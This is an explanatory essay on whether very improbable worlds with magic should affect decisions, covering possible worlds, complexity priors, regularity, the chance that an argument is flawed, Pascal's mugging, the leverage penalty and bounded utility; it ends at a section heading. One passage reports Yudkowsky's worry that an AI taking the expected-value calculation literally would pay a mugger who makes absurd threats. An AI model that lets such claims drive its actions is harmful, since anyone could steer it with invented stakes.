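# Should a very improbable world with magic affect what we do, and does it matter who brought it up?

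## What is the argument about improbable worlds with magic?

Philosophers and decision theorists often reason about situations that nobody expects to meet, such as a world where spells work or one where the sun vanishes on a particular date. Some people think such a world should not affect real decisions. They argue that it is so improbable that it hardly counts, and that it stands out from countless equally improbable worlds only because somebody mentioned it. Anyone who wants to dismiss an extreme scenario, including one about artificial intelligence, can make the same two arguments, so it matters how strong they are.

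No published paper appears to contain the argument in exactly this form. Its parts come from philosophical work on possibility and from the theory of rational choice. Some of the closest discussions are online exchanges in which people test that theory on strange cases.

### Possible worlds, weight, expected value and salience

A possible world is a complete way things could be, and the actual world is one of many. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modal Metaphysics* gives the example "It is possible for me to be a dentist", said by someone who is not one. The sentence seems true, but nothing in the speaker's actual career makes it true. Some philosophers, including W.V.O. Quine, reject talk of possibility as incoherent. Most metaphysicians instead follow Saul Kripke's work of 1959 and 1963 and take the sentence to mean that the speaker is a dentist in at least one possible world.

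Philosophers have used the term "possible world" at least since Leibniz, long before Kripke, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Possible Worlds*. They still disagree about what the other worlds are. David Lewis held that they exist as concretely as ours does, while others take them to be abstract objects, roughly complete descriptions. The argument about magic relies only on the ordinary practice of considering how things might turn out, so it doesn't depend on either view.

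A world with magic is a possible world whose laws allow effects, such as spells, that do not occur according to our evidence. Any short description of magic fits an enormous number of complete worlds, which differ in the details it leaves out. "The world in which the spell is real" is shorthand for all of them together.

The weight of a possible world is how much it counts in a decision. Usually this is the probability a person gives it. The online essay *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?* favours another reading, in which the weights represent how much we care about the various worlds. The arithmetic is the same either way, so a person who gives a world a trillionth of her total weight will do very little for its sake, whether she doubts that it is actual or cares little about what happens in it.

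One reason to give a world with magic so little weight comes from Solomonoff induction, a common method of assigning weights to hypotheses before any evidence comes in. It treats each hypothesis as a computer program that could have produced everything a person observes, and gives longer programs less weight. *Probabilities are not the right concept* uses the example of the sun ceasing to exist on June 1. A program for that world needs a special clause about June 1, so it is longer than a program without the clause and gets less weight. Each extra bit, a single 0 or 1, halves the weight, so 20 extra bits make a hypothesis about a million times less probable, a figure that *Pascal's Muggle* also uses. Forty extra bits make it about a trillion times less probable.

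Expected value is the standard way to combine weights with what is at stake. It is the sum of each outcome's probability times its value. A ticket with a 1 in 10 chance of winning $50, and otherwise worth nothing, has an expected value of $5. Someone who decides by expected value would pay $4 for it but not $6.

Salience is how much a possibility stands out in someone's attention. It can be completely unrelated to the possibility's weight. A passenger who has just read about a plane crash thinks about crashing as she boards, although the article has not made her flight more dangerous.

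### The coin on the wall

A stranger tells a passer-by that a spell will kill 10,000 people tonight unless she leaves a $1 coin on a wall. Suppose she gives the world in which this is true a weight of 1 in a trillion and values saving a life at $10 million. The 10,000 lives are then worth $100 billion to her, and multiplying that by 1 in a trillion gives an expected benefit of 10 cents. This is less than the $1 she would give up, so she keeps the coin.

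In symbols, let p be the weight of the world in which the spell is real and the coin stops it, N the number of people at risk, V the value of a life and c the cost of complying. Leaving the coin is worth it only if

p × N × V > c.

With the stranger's figures, the left side is $0.10 and the right side is $1, so she keeps the coin. The two sides would be equal if either her weight were ten times higher, at 1 in 100 billion, or the stranger had spoken of 100,000 people instead of 10,000. A factor of ten is not a wide margin when the weight is a guess and the stranger can name any number of victims.

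The weight of 1 in a trillion is only an assumption, and there is some reason to think it is too high. The stranger could have described many other spells, which might require leaving a button instead of a coin, on a doorstep instead of a wall, at 9.14 instead of 9.15. A thousand choices each for the object, the place and the minute would give a billion possible spells. If each were the only spell in force in its own separate set of worlds, and each set had a weight of 1 in a trillion, the weights would add up to 1 in a thousand. Hardly anyone who keeps the coin would agree that there is a 1 in a thousand chance of a lethal spell being in force tonight. Anyone who disagrees would have to give most of the spells a weight well below 1 in a trillion.

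These other spells also show what is odd about the stranger's request. The passer-by has never left a button on a doorstep to save 10,000 people, or thought that she should. If a one-in-a-trillion chance were enough to make her leave the coin, it would also make her do many other things, some of which she could not do together.

### The argument in steps

Put in order, the reasoning is this:

1. Worlds with magic have tiny weight, because their laws allow effects that our evidence says do not occur.
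2. A tiny weight moves a decision only if the stakes are large enough to make up for it and nothing offsets them.
3. One particular world with magic seems to matter because a speaker picked it out from many others of about the same weight.
4. The speaker's choice is normally no evidence that the world he picked is the actual one.
5. So the fact that he raised it gives no reason to act differently.

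"Offsets" in step 2 refers to mirror hypotheses, which are improbable hypotheses on which the same act has the opposite effect. Here, the mirror hypothesis is that leaving the coin on the wall sets off the spell. If that world has weight q, the benefit of leaving the coin changes from p × N × V to (p − q) × N × V, which is zero when p and q are equal and negative when q is larger.

Steps 1 and 2 concern weight, and they are enough to settle what the passer-by should have done before she met anybody. She had 10 cents' worth of reason to put a coin on the wall and a dollar's worth of reason not to. Steps 3 and 4 concern salience, and they answer the natural reply that the stranger's warning changes things. If the stranger's words are no evidence for the spell, the conversation changes only her attention to it, not the weight she gives it.

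The conclusion does not quite follow from the four steps as they stand. Step 2 gives a condition under which a tiny weight would matter, so reaching step 5 also requires showing that the case at hand fails that condition. The multiplication shows this for the coin, but it has to be redone for a scenario with different stakes and a different cost. The argument therefore does not justify dismissing a scenario without looking at the numbers.

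The phrase "no reason to act differently" is imprecise. The passer-by does have a reason to leave the coin, if nothing offsets that reason, but it is worth only 10 cents. The argument supports the claim that this reason is too small to act on and that the stranger has not added to it.

### Three claims that are easy to confuse

A story about spells need not contradict itself, so worlds with magic are possible, and the argument gives them a small weight instead of none. People who hear the argument often take it for a claim that magic is impossible, partly because some people call a thing impossible when they mean that it is far too unlikely to plan for. Making a billion dollars by letting a random number generator choose one's shares is impossible in that loose sense, but it could still happen. The difference between a small weight and zero matters in practice. When a person learns something,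 she revises a probability by multiplying it by a factor that reflects how well the evidence fits, and zero times any factor is still zero. Someone who gave magic a weight of exactly zero could watch spells work every day for a year without becoming less sure that magic does not exist.

Worlds with magic can be worth thinking about. Novelists think about them as part of their work, and philosophers use impossible-sounding cases to find out what their principles imply. Questions about such cases can have definite answers. A computer program that accepts any text and returns 0 or 1 has a fixed output for "the sky is green", even if nobody ever types those words. Similarly, a person can work out what she would do if the sky turned green tomorrow without expecting it to. The passer-by has to think about the spell at least briefly to reach her 10-cent figure, but she can reasonably limit the time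 she spends on it, since an hour of her evening is worth more than 10 cents.

The argument claims only that a world with magic should not change a decision that has actual costs in the world she lives in. If she was going to empty her pockets anyway and did not mind whether the coin ended up on the wall or on the pavement beside it, then c is zero, and even 10 cents of expected benefit is enough to favour the wall. To argue that the spell should make no difference even then, one has to rely on the mirror hypothesis and show that q is at least as large as p.

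### Where the main objections apply

One objection to step 1 is that the weight given to magic must be low enough to ignore but not so low that nothing could ever raise it. A person who gives magic too little weight will keep explaining away a spell that is taking effect in front of her. Anyone who defends the step has to find a weight that meets both requirements and justify it by something other than convenience.

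The best-known difficulty with the part of step 2 about stakes is Pascal's mugging, in which someone demands a small payment by making a very improbable claim that a vast amount is at stake. The stranger can overcome the passer-by's margin of ten, for example, by adding a zero or two to the number of victims. *Pascal's Muggle*, by the writer who devised the case, describes the general problem. As a hypothesis gets more complex, a complexity penalty shrinks its weight exponentially, but the size of the universe it describes can grow enormously faster than that. Scenarios with probabilities of 2<sup>−100</sup> or less, under one in a million trillion trillion, would then dominate all the decisions of anyone who follows expected value. No fixed penalty of this kind protects step 2 from this problem, and the coin example avoids it only because its figures are modest.

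Another objection accepts that mirror hypotheses exist but denies that they cancel exactly. It comes up in *Does UDT *really* get counter-factually mugged?*, an online discussion of updateless decision theory (UDT). Under UDT, a person chooses the policy that is best by the probabilities she held before observing anything, and keeps to it afterwards. The discussion concerns a puzzle called counterfactual mugging, in which a reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, he asks for $100, and if it lands heads, he pays $10,000, but only to people who he predicts would have handed over the $100 on tails. Someone might refuse to pay because there could equally be an "anti-mugger" who rewards people for refusing. A comment quoted in the discussion replies that the reason to pay is that muggers are more likely to exist than anti-muggers. Similarly, an offering in a spell could be more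 likely to prevent a disaster than to cause one. Stories in which it prevents one are more familiar, though that may have no bearing on p or q. If the offering is a $1 coin, the gap between p and q would have to exceed 1 in 100 billion to matter, but if the action is free, any gap would matter.

Few people dispute step 3 as a description of how attention works. Giving one hypothesis special attention without the evidence needed to single it out is a mistake known as privileging the hypothesis. Whether the stranger has made this mistake, or led the passer-by into it, depends on step 4, which is qualified by the word "normally". People often mention things because they are true. If the stranger had said that the next bridge was closed, the passer-by would have been right to turn back, because strangers say that far more often when a bridge is closed than when it is open.

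The likelihood ratio of an observation is how many times more likely the observation is if a hypothesis is true than if it is false. In the coin example, with a starting weight of 1 in a trillion, a ratio a little above ten would be enough to make the coin worth leaving. Ordinary testimony about bridges easily exceeds that ratio, so a defender of step 4 has to explain why testimony about spells does not. The most plausible explanation is that people would tell such stories about equally often whether or not any spell were real.

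## How much weight does a world with magic get?

The weight of 1 in a trillion for the stranger's spell was only an assumption. People who want to justify a figure like this usually start from the complexity prior, which Solomonoff induction uses to set its starting weights. It gives a hypothesis a weight of about 2<sup>−K</sup>, where K is the length in bits of the shortest computer program that produces what the hypothesis describes. A weight of 1 in a trillion corresponds to a K of about 40 bits.

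### Where the number comes from

The formula gives the chance of producing a particular program by tossing a fair coin for each bit. Each bit has a 1 in 2 chance of coming out right, so the chance for a program of K bits is 2<sup>−K</sup>. But there are 2<sup>K</sup> strings of K bits, so if every string were a program, the programs of each length would have a total weight of 1, and the total over all lengths would be infinite. The usual solution is to choose a language in which no program is the beginning of a longer one. The strings 0, 10 and 11 meet this condition, and their weights of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4 add up to 1.

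In *Occam's Razor*, Yudkowsky (2007) explains why each extra bit in a program should halve its weight. Suppose a coin lands heads, tails, tails, heads, heads, tails. The hypothesis that someone fixed the coin to land in that order fits the result 64 times better than the hypothesis that the coin is fair. But the fixed-coin program needs six extra bits to store the results, which makes its weight 64 times smaller, so the two factors cancel. With a smaller penalty, a person would eventually decide that all fair coins are fixed.

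If a program for a world with magic and a program for a world with ordinary laws both fit everything observed so far, the ratio of their weights depends only on how many more bits the magical one needs. Giving the spell a weight of 1 in a trillion therefore means that it adds about 40 bits. Many programs may contain the same spell, and their weights add up. For example, 1,024 programs with 50 extra bits each have the same total weight as one program with 40 extra bits.

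At eight bits per character, 40 bits is only five characters of ordinary text, which is probably too few to describe the coin, the wall, the deadline and the deaths. If the description took 1,000 bits, or 125 characters, the weight would be about 10<sup>−301</sup>. Taken literally, the complexity prior therefore makes the spell far less likely than 1 in a trillion. The number of victims makes little difference, because "10 billion" is hardly longer to write than "10,000". Lowering the weight as the stakes grow requires a separate rule, such as the leverage penalty.

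### Why "a wizard did it" is a long program

"A wizard did it" is only four words long, so it seems like one of the simplest explanations. Yudkowsky discusses a similar line from the novelist Robert Heinlein, who said that the simplest explanation is always "The lady down the street is a witch; she did it."

Yudkowsky answers that the sentence is short only because the listener already knows what a witch is. A speaker could replace the whole sentence with one invented word, but would have to explain the word first. He compares Thor with Maxwell's equations of electricity and magnetism. Most people find an angry god throwing lightning much easier to understand, but a program that simulates the equations is far shorter than one that simulates an intelligent being with emotions.

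Our world already contains intelligent beings, so a program for a world with wizards may need no extra code for their minds, but it still needs extra code to make spells respond to what people do. A program for ordinary physics tracks things like particles and fields, and people result from its rules. It has no separate entry for "person", "coin" or "intention". For a spell to respond when someone leaves a coin on a wall, the program needs an additional rule that specifies which arrangements of particles count as leaving a coin on a wall.

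Explaining an event by witchcraft also doesn't shorten the description of what happened. Someone who says that a witch produced the sequence 0101010101 still has to give the whole sequence. One reader of *Occam's Razor* objected that a witch would be more likely to produce a regular sequence than a random-looking one. Yudkowsky replied that one could then describe the regularity and leave out the witch.

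### The choice of language

The length of a program depends on the programming language. In *Probabilities are not the right concept*, David Matolcsi imagines a friend who claims there is a 50% chance that Bigfoot is standing in the next room. Some contrived language has a very short command for "the laws of physics plus Bigfoot next door", so the friend's hypothesis is simple in that language. One could just as easily design a language with a short command for the stranger's spell.

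The standard defence is that the choice of language can change the weights only by a limited factor. Anyone can write an interpreter, a program in one language that runs programs written in another. If an interpreter for language B takes c bits in language A, a hypothesis needs at most c more bits in A than in B. Its weight in A is therefore at least 2<sup>−c</sup> times its weight in B. This factor doesn't change as evidence comes in, so enough evidence will outweigh it.

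That is little help to someone who has to decide now. Even if c were only 40, a hypothesis with a weight of 1/2 in one language could have a weight of about 1 in 2 trillion in the other, and real interpreters are usually much longer than 40 bits. Matolcsi makes the same complaint about Bigfoot. He has limited evidence and wants to know whether to go next door. One could rule out contrived languages, but this requires a way to identify them, and any measure of a language's simplicity seems to depend on yet another language.

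The earlier count of rival spells provides a weaker argument that works in every language. If there are also a thousand options each for the victims and the manner of death, the billion spells become 10<sup>15</sup>. Their weights cannot add up to more than 1, so at most a trillion of them can have a weight of 1 in a trillion or more, and at least 99.9% must have less. This doesn't prove that the stranger's spell is one of the low-weight ones, but anyone who makes an exception for it needs a reason, and a language designed after the stranger told the story doesn't provide one.

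### Why not zero?

Many philosophers refuse to round a weight like 10<sup>−301</sup> down to zero because they accept regularity, the principle that every possibility should have a weight above zero. One reason for regularity is that evidence can never raise a weight of exactly zero, even if magic appears to be happening.

Another reason comes from betting. Suppose the passer-by gives the spell zero weight, and someone asks her to sign a contract that hands over everything she owns if the spell works tonight and gives her nothing in return. Her expected loss is zero, so expected value gives her no reason to refuse. Yet if the spell is possible, she could lose everything. Any positive weight, however small, would be enough to make her refuse.

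The main objections to regularity involve infinitely many possibilities. If someone tosses a fair coin forever, it seems possible that every toss lands heads. The probability of this must be less than 1/2, less than 1/4, less than 1/8 and so on, so the only ordinary number it can be is zero. Some defenders of regularity respond with infinitesimals, which are greater than zero but smaller than every positive ordinary number.

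Infinitesimals have their own problem. Let x be the probability that all the tosses land heads. This is half the probability that all the tosses from the second onwards land heads, because the first toss also has to land heads. But these later tosses form an endless series just like the original one, so the probability that they all land heads should also be x. Then x equals half of x, which is only true if x is zero. Defenders of regularity therefore have to say that the two series have different probabilities of landing all heads, although they differ only in when they start.

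None of this gives much support to assigning magic zero weight. The coin argument concerns a single complete sequence of results. "At least one of the first ten tosses lands heads" has a probability of more than 99.9%, even though every complete sequence it includes has probability zero. In the same way, worlds with magic could together have positive weight even if each complete world had none.

The complexity prior only partly satisfies regularity. It gives positive weight to every world that a program can produce and zero to all others. Matolcsi recalls an old question from Wei Dai, a writer on decision theory, about aliens who have proved trustworthy and benevolent and who say they have a halting oracle, a device that can tell whether any given program will ever stop running. Alan Turing proved that no program can do this, so the complexity prior gives the aliens' claim zero weight. Matolcsi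 doubts that anyone should be so certain that a computer program produced everything we observe. A fortune-teller with the same ability would clearly be magic, so the prior completely rules out some kinds of magic without any evidence against them.

### The chance that the reasoning is wrong

The strongest challenge to very small weights is that the reasoning behind them could be mistaken. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, studied this problem for catastrophic risks, in a paper that the *Journal of Risk Research* published in 2010. If X is the event in question, then

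P(X) = P(X | argument sound) × P(argument sound) + P(X | argument unsound) × P(argument unsound).

The vertical bar means "given that". If an argument puts the probability of a catastrophe at 1 in a billion, that figure is only the probability given that the argument is sound. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument is flawed, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of the catastrophe if it is. The first part of the sum is just under 1 in a billion and the second part is 1 in a million. The total is about a thousand times the stated figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

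The correction could raise or lower the estimate. But when the stated probability is extremely low, almost any probability we assign to the event if the argument fails will be higher. The same applies to claims that something is impossible. Even if the event has a probability of zero when the argument is sound, its overall probability can still be positive, because the argument may be unsound.

A 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw is not especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as the top ones. They also discuss a safety analysis of the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, a US particle accelerator, which put the chance of producing a dangerous form of matter below 2 in a billion per year of operation. The calculation took about 30 steps, so even a 1 in 10,000 chance of error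 at each step would give a 0.3% chance of a mistake somewhere. Five years after the collider started running, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a gap in the argument. It relied on the Earth's survival as evidence of safety, although nobody would be around to observe the Earth's destruction. Their own estimate was still below 1 in a trillion per year, so a flawed argument can still reach a reassuring conclusion that is right.

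*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of probabilities below 10<sup>−40</sup> at a conference on global catastrophic risks. Accepting such a number would require almost unlimited confidence in the theory and the calculation. The same criticism applies to the figure of 10<sup>−301</sup> for the spell, especially because it depends on the choice of programming language.

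The numbers from the catastrophe example don't fit the passer-by's case. If she copied them, the weight of the spell would rise from 1 in a trillion to about 1 in a million, and leaving the coin would be worth $100,000. The second 1 in 1,000 is far too high for this one spell, because a mistake in her reasoning about magic would give her no reason to favor it over at least a billion others like it.

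Suppose those billion spells are equally likely, and there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that one of them is in force if her reasoning is flawed. Then even if her reasoning is flawed, the stranger's spell has a probability of 1 in a trillion. The table gives the results, and every row assumes a 1 in 1,000 chance that her reasoning is flawed.

| Weight if the reasoning is sound | Weight if it is flawed | Overall weight | Value of leaving the coin |
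|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a trillion | 1 in 1,000 | about 1 in a million | about $100,000 |
| 1 in a trillion | 1 in a trillion | 1 in a trillion | 10 cents |
| 10<sup>−301</sup> | 1 in a trillion | 1 in 10<sup>15</sup> | 0.01 cents |

In the last row, the possibility of error makes the weight enormously larger, but still too small to justify spending a dollar. Starting from 1 in a trillion, the spell would justify that only if its probability, given that the reasoning is flawed, were at least about 1 in 110 million. Treating the billion spells equally can't give a probability that high, because even if one of them were certain to be in force, each would have a probability of only 1 in a billion.

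It therefore matters most whether a flaw would favour some hypotheses over others, as flaws in physics often do. Lord Kelvin estimated that the Earth was between 20 and 40 million years old because nobody yet knew about radioactive heating. Ord and colleagues give examples of mistaken theories, such as phlogiston and the Ptolemaic system, and the theories that replaced them also described regular laws. Doubts about current physics should therefore raise the weight of unknown physical effects much more than the weight of spells that respond to coins. A hypothesis with a plausible mechanism can also gain much more from such doubts than one without, which is why the worry about particle colliders was more serious than the worry about the wall.

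Ord and colleagues considered the objection that their argument proves too much, since nobody can rule out that dropping a pencil will destroy the world. They replied that without a plausible mechanism, *not* dropping the pencil seems just as likely to destroy the world. This reply appeals to a mirror hypothesis. They also accepted that some very small probabilities are reliable, because otherwise nobody could run a lottery. People can check a lottery's odds by inspecting its simple mechanism and its results over many draws, but they can't check the weight of a world with magic this way.

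A second, independent argument against magic can reduce the problem. If each argument had a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of both being flawed would be 1 in a million. The passer-by could use the complexity prior as one argument and the long record of failed spells as the other. But these are probably not independent. Past failures are evidence about tonight only if the world is regular, and preferring simple programs is one way of assuming that it is.

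### Weight as a measure of caring

So far we have treated weight as probability. Wei Dai's *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?* compares this with other readings. In one reading, only one world is real, and the weights describe our beliefs about which one it is. In two others, all possible worlds are real, and the weights describe either our beliefs about which one we are in or how real each one is. Dai favours a fourth reading, in which all possible worlds are real and the weights measure how much we care about each.

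His reason is that the starting weights are arbitrary in every case. They are supposed to represent complete ignorance, but anyone who uses the complexity prior has already chosen a programming language, with no observations to base that choice on. Dai thinks this is less of a problem for values than for beliefs, because people are allowed to have arbitrary values.

The arithmetic is the same on either reading, so people's choices alone cannot settle which one is correct. The passer-by's 10 cents could also come from a mixture of the two, such as a probability of 1 in a million and a millionth of her normal concern for anyone in a world where the spell is real. Vladimir Nesov, another participant in these forum discussions, has similarly argued that the physical world matters to our decisions because we care about what happens in it.

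Some readers of Dai's essay thought that this would permit wishful thinking. One of them asked why, if weights are a matter of caring, we shouldn't care only about worlds where everything turns out well. Nothing seems to prevent someone from caring about worlds where people get what they want in proportion to how much of their skin they cover in red paint, either. Dai asked in return whether the reader would put all his money into lottery tickets if he became convinced that all possible worlds were real. If not, he already cares more about simple worlds. Dai's reply describes most people's behavior reasonably well, but it gives someone who does care about the red-paint worlds no reason to stop.

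A participant in a discussion with Nesov raised a different problem. He was confident that no pink elephant would appear next to him when he submitted his comment, because nothing like that had ever happened before, not because he cared more about worlds without pink elephants. Nesov held that when we reason about a situation, real or not, our expectations have to follow from its description, so other worlds with elephants in them are irrelevant.

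The elephant example convincingly describes what expectations are like. A person could badly want an elephant to appear, and care more about worlds in which one does, while still being sure that it won't. But past experience alone doesn't determine what to expect, because a world in which the first pink elephant appears at noon tomorrow fits all the evidence so far just as well as a world in which none ever appears. To expect no elephant, a person must already have given the more regular world a higher starting weight, which brings back Dai's problem of arbitrariness.

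Someone might give the stranger's spell a weight of 1 in 2. If weight is probability, she is making a mistake, and we can argue with her about evidence and complexity. But if weight measures how much she cares about each world, she may simply have unusual values. So anyone who wants to persuade people who don't already agree that worlds with magic have tiny weight needs to treat weight as probability.

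Matolcsi avoids the choice by declining to give probabilities for supernatural claims. Instead, he asks which action is at stake, and he says he mostly acts as if the world were purely material. But a passer-by who took this approach would still have to decide whether to keep her coin. If she goes by expected value, with the original figures and no mirror hypothesis, keeping it in effect gives the spell a weight of at most 1 in 100 billion, even if she won't name a figure.

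## Can enormous stakes make up for a tiny probability?

Suppose the stranger says that the spell will kill 1 million people instead of 10,000. If the passer-by still gives the spell a weight of 1 in a trillion and values a life at $10 million, leaving the coin now has an expected benefit of $10, ten times what it costs. She has learned nothing new about spells, but because the stranger named a larger number, the tiny weight no longer justifies keeping the coin.

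She could reply that 1 in a trillion was far too high, and that a 1,000-bit description of the spell gives it a weight of about 10<sup>−301</sup>. The stranger can then threaten 10<sup>400</sup> people. The larger number hardly lengthens the description, so the expected benefit of leaving the coin is about 10<sup>106</sup> dollars. The observable universe has about 10<sup>80</sup> atoms, so these victims would have to live somewhere else, and the program would need extra code to describe that place. If that code took another 300 bits, the expected benefit would still be about $5 quadrillion.

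Leaving the coin is worth it if p × N × V > c. To justify keeping the coin, she can let p fall as N rises, let the value of saving N lives grow more slowly than N, or stop multiplying once p is small enough. Philosophers have defended all three options, but each has consequences that are hard to accept in other cases.

### From Pascal's wager to Pascal's mugging

The best-known early argument that enormous stakes can make up for a tiny probability is Pascal's wager, from a 1670 book by the French mathematician Blaise Pascal. If God exists, a believer gains infinite happiness, and if not, she loses little by believing. Any positive probability multiplied by infinity is infinite, so on this argument she should try to believe however unlikely God's existence is.

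The infinite reward makes the argument strong, but it also creates problems. Half of infinity is still infinity, so a person who tosses a coin and tries to believe only if it lands heads has the same infinite expectation as a person who simply tries. So does someone who goes for a walk, if there is any chance they will become religious along the way. There are also many possible gods, including one who admits only atheists to heaven, and when every reward is infinite, it is easy to argue that the rewards cancel out.

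Pascal's mugging keeps the structure of the wager but makes the stakes finite. In Yudkowsky's (2007) original version, someone demands five dollars and threatens to use "magic powers from outside the Matrix" to simulate and kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people. The arrows are a notation for very large numbers. 3↑↑3 is 3 to the power of 3<sup>3</sup>, or about 7.6 trillion. 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of about 7.6 trillion 3s, each the exponent of the one below. The mugger's number has a fourth arrow, which makes it far larger still.

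Yudkowsky accepted that such powers are much more complex than the phrase suggests. But the number of victims is so large that dividing it by any ordinary penalty for complexity hardly changes it. He said he would sooner doubt his understanding of rationality than pay. He worried about an artificial intelligence that followed the calculation literally, because it would have no instinct to dismiss the offer as absurd.

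In *Pascal's mugging*, Bostrom (2009) turned the case into a dialogue with smaller numbers. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to repay him many times over. Pascal doesn't believe him. The mugger then claims to have magical powers from the Seventh Dimension. Pascal says there is a 1 in 10 quadrillion chance that the mugger has these powers and will keep his promise, however much he offers. The wallet is worth one happy day to Pascal. The mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion extra happy days, which have an expected value of 100 days, so Pascal hands over the wallet for an expected net gain of 99 days.

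Baumann (2009) pointed out in a reply to Bostrom that the mugger names the reward only after Pascal has committed himself to a probability. The mugger can therefore always choose a reward large enough to make the offer attractive. Earlier in the dialogue, Pascal gives a 1 in 1,000 chance that the mugger will repay 100 livres, but a much lower chance that he will repay 20,000, because he doubts that the man has so much money. Pascal could have kept lowering the probability each time the promise grew.

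A complexity prior lowers the probability, but not by enough to offset the largest promises. To offset a promise of a googol lives (10<sup>100</sup>), the hypothesis would have to be about 332 bits long, which is plausible for a story about other dimensions. Offsetting a googolplex lives (a 1 followed by a googol zeros) would take more than a googol bits, although the word "googolplex" has only ten letters. Yudkowsky later complained that Bostrom's figure was too small to show the problem, because he was willing to give a random person's claim to such powers a probability below 1 in 10<sup>18</sup>. He thinks the difficulty starts only with numbers like a googolplex, which take two rounds of exponentiation to build.

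The same mismatch affects people who never meet a mugger. If the stakes grow faster than the weights shrink, each more complex group of hypotheses can add more to an act's expected value than the one before, and the sum never converges. *Pascal's Muggle* treats this as the more serious problem. Someone who combines a complexity prior with unlimited stakes gets no answer about whether to pay the stranger, or even about ordinary choices such as what to have for lunch.

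### Making large claims less probable

In a comment on Yudkowsky's original post, the economist Robin Hanson suggested that what a random person claims to be able to cause should correlate only weakly with disasters that affect many people. *Pascal's Muggle* develops this idea into the leverage penalty, under which the probability of being able to decide the fate of N people is proportional to 1/N.

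The reasoning is that among N people, only a few can make a choice that settles what happens to all N. If we allow ten people to share responsibility for an outcome, and each person's fate to depend on ten such decisions, a randomly chosen person has at most a 100 in N chance of being one of those responsible. That limit is 1 in 10,000 when N is 1 million, and too small to write out as a decimal when N is a googolplex.

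Leaving the factor of 100 aside, let w be the weight that the stranger's story would have if nobody's special position were involved. The penalty makes the overall weight w/N, so the expected benefit of leaving the coin is

(w/N) × N × V = w × V.

The number of victims cancels out. If w is 1 in a trillion, the coin buys a thousandth of a cent of benefit, whether the stranger names a thousand victims or a googolplex. With a weaker penalty, the number would still matter. If the weight fell only with the square root of N, the stranger could make the benefit ten times larger by naming a hundred times as many victims.

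The leverage penalty cannot replace the complexity prior, because without the prior w would be 1 and the coin would be worth $10 million. In *Pascal's Muggle*, a mugger offers to save N people for $5, and his victim answers that the chance of this is exactly 1/N. The expected result is then one life saved for $5, which the mugger calls a bargain. If we also count a 1/(N + 1) chance of saving N + 1 lives, and so on, each possibility adds one more expected life and the total grows without limit. Yudkowsky therefore recommends combining both penalties, though he calls the proposal weak and the problem still open.

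Nothing in physics makes an event rarer because it would hurt more people. Yudkowsky gives the example of the physicists who had to calculate whether an atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere. They could not have skipped the calculation by assuming that so many deaths must be unlikely. Hanson's reasoning avoids this mistake because it concerns how rare it is for anyone to have so much influence. Unlike the passer-by, the physicists had ordinary evidence that they were in that unusual position.

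The penalty works better against some muggings than others. Bostrom's mugger offers a vast number of happy days to Pascal alone, so counting the people affected gives no reason to doubt him. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post suggested restating every mugging as a threat to create a huge quantity of "disutility", without saying how many people would suffer it. A defender of the penalty could count moments of life instead of people and argue that few moments can determine what happens in a vast number of others. That might cover Bostrom's case, but it is harder to apply to a threat of one brief experience of unimaginable intensity.

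Some people would skip the calculation and be extremely confident that the mugger is lying. A forum post titled *what is so wrong with the dogmatic solution to recklessness* defends this as the most promising way to justify refusing to pay, but it admits that assigning lower probabilities to large effects will still leave some long shots worth taking. Lowering the probabilities enough to justify refusing every mugger can also make a true claim almost impossible to believe when evidence for it arrives.

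### Putting a limit on value

The passer-by could also leave the probability alone and deny that saving ten times as many people is always ten times as good. If her utility function, the scale on which she measures how good outcomes are, has an upper limit, then beyond some point additional victims add almost no value to saving them all. The expected benefit can't exceed that limit multiplied by the probability she gives the spell, whatever number the stranger names.

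At a weight of 1 in a trillion, leaving the coin is a bad deal only if her limit is below $1 trillion, the value she gives to 100,000 lives. She would then have to treat the deaths of a million people as no worse than the deaths of 100,000, which is a lot to accept to keep a dollar. A more humane limit might be the value of all 8 billion living people, or $80 quadrillion. But the stranger could then raise the expected benefit to $80,000, and she would have to leave the coin.

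The limit therefore helps only if the spell's weight is already very low. With a limit of $80 quadrillion, the weight has to be below 1 in 80 quadrillion. A weight of 10<sup>−301</sup> is far below that, so the coin is safe. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post stated the general rule that if the values of outcomes can differ by a factor of X, a person can still end up betting on scenarios with a probability of 1/X.

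The St Petersburg paradox gives independent support for bounded utility. In this game, someone tosses a fair coin until it lands heads, and the player wins 2<sup>n</sup> units of value if that happens on toss n. The chance of that is 1 in 2<sup>n</sup>, so every possible n adds one unit to the expected value. There is no largest n, so the expected value is infinite, and a player who goes by expected value should give up any finite amount to play, even though she has a 50% chance of winning only 2 units. If her utility has an upper limit, her expected utility from the game is finite.

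Yudkowsky answered that there is no need to limit utility, since any real casino has limited resources and can't pay the largest prizes. This is a good reason not to worry about casinos, but it doesn't help much with worlds with magic, where the person making the offer claims to have whatever resources the prize requires.

Another commenter cited a theorem by the philosopher Vann McGee. According to the theorem, anyone who has unbounded utility and thinks infinitely many states of the world are possible can face a set of bets that each look acceptable but together guarantee a loss. The commenter also claimed that replacing an unbounded utility f with the bounded f/(f + 1) loses nothing, because it keeps all outcomes in the same order.

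The bounded scale keeps outcomes in the same order, but it can change choices between gambles. Suppose one outcome has f = 1 and a better one has f = 9. Consider a gamble with a 50% chance of the better outcome and a 50% chance of an outcome worth zero. On the original scale, the gamble has an expected value of 4.5, so it is better than getting the first outcome for sure. On the bounded scale, the two outcomes are worth 0.5 and 0.9, so the gamble is worth 0.45 and getting the first outcome for sure is better. Adopting a bounded scale to deal with muggers may therefore also change a person's decisions about ordinary risks, where the probabilities aren't tiny and the stakes aren't enormous.

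According to a participant in the same discussion, Michael Vassar suggested counting any number of identical lives as one. The number of possible different human lives is finite, so this limits how many lives can count without setting an arbitrary figure. But the limit is far too high to protect the passer-by at a weight of 1 in a trillion, and it doesn't apply if the stranger threatens something other than human deaths.

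### Ignoring small probabilities

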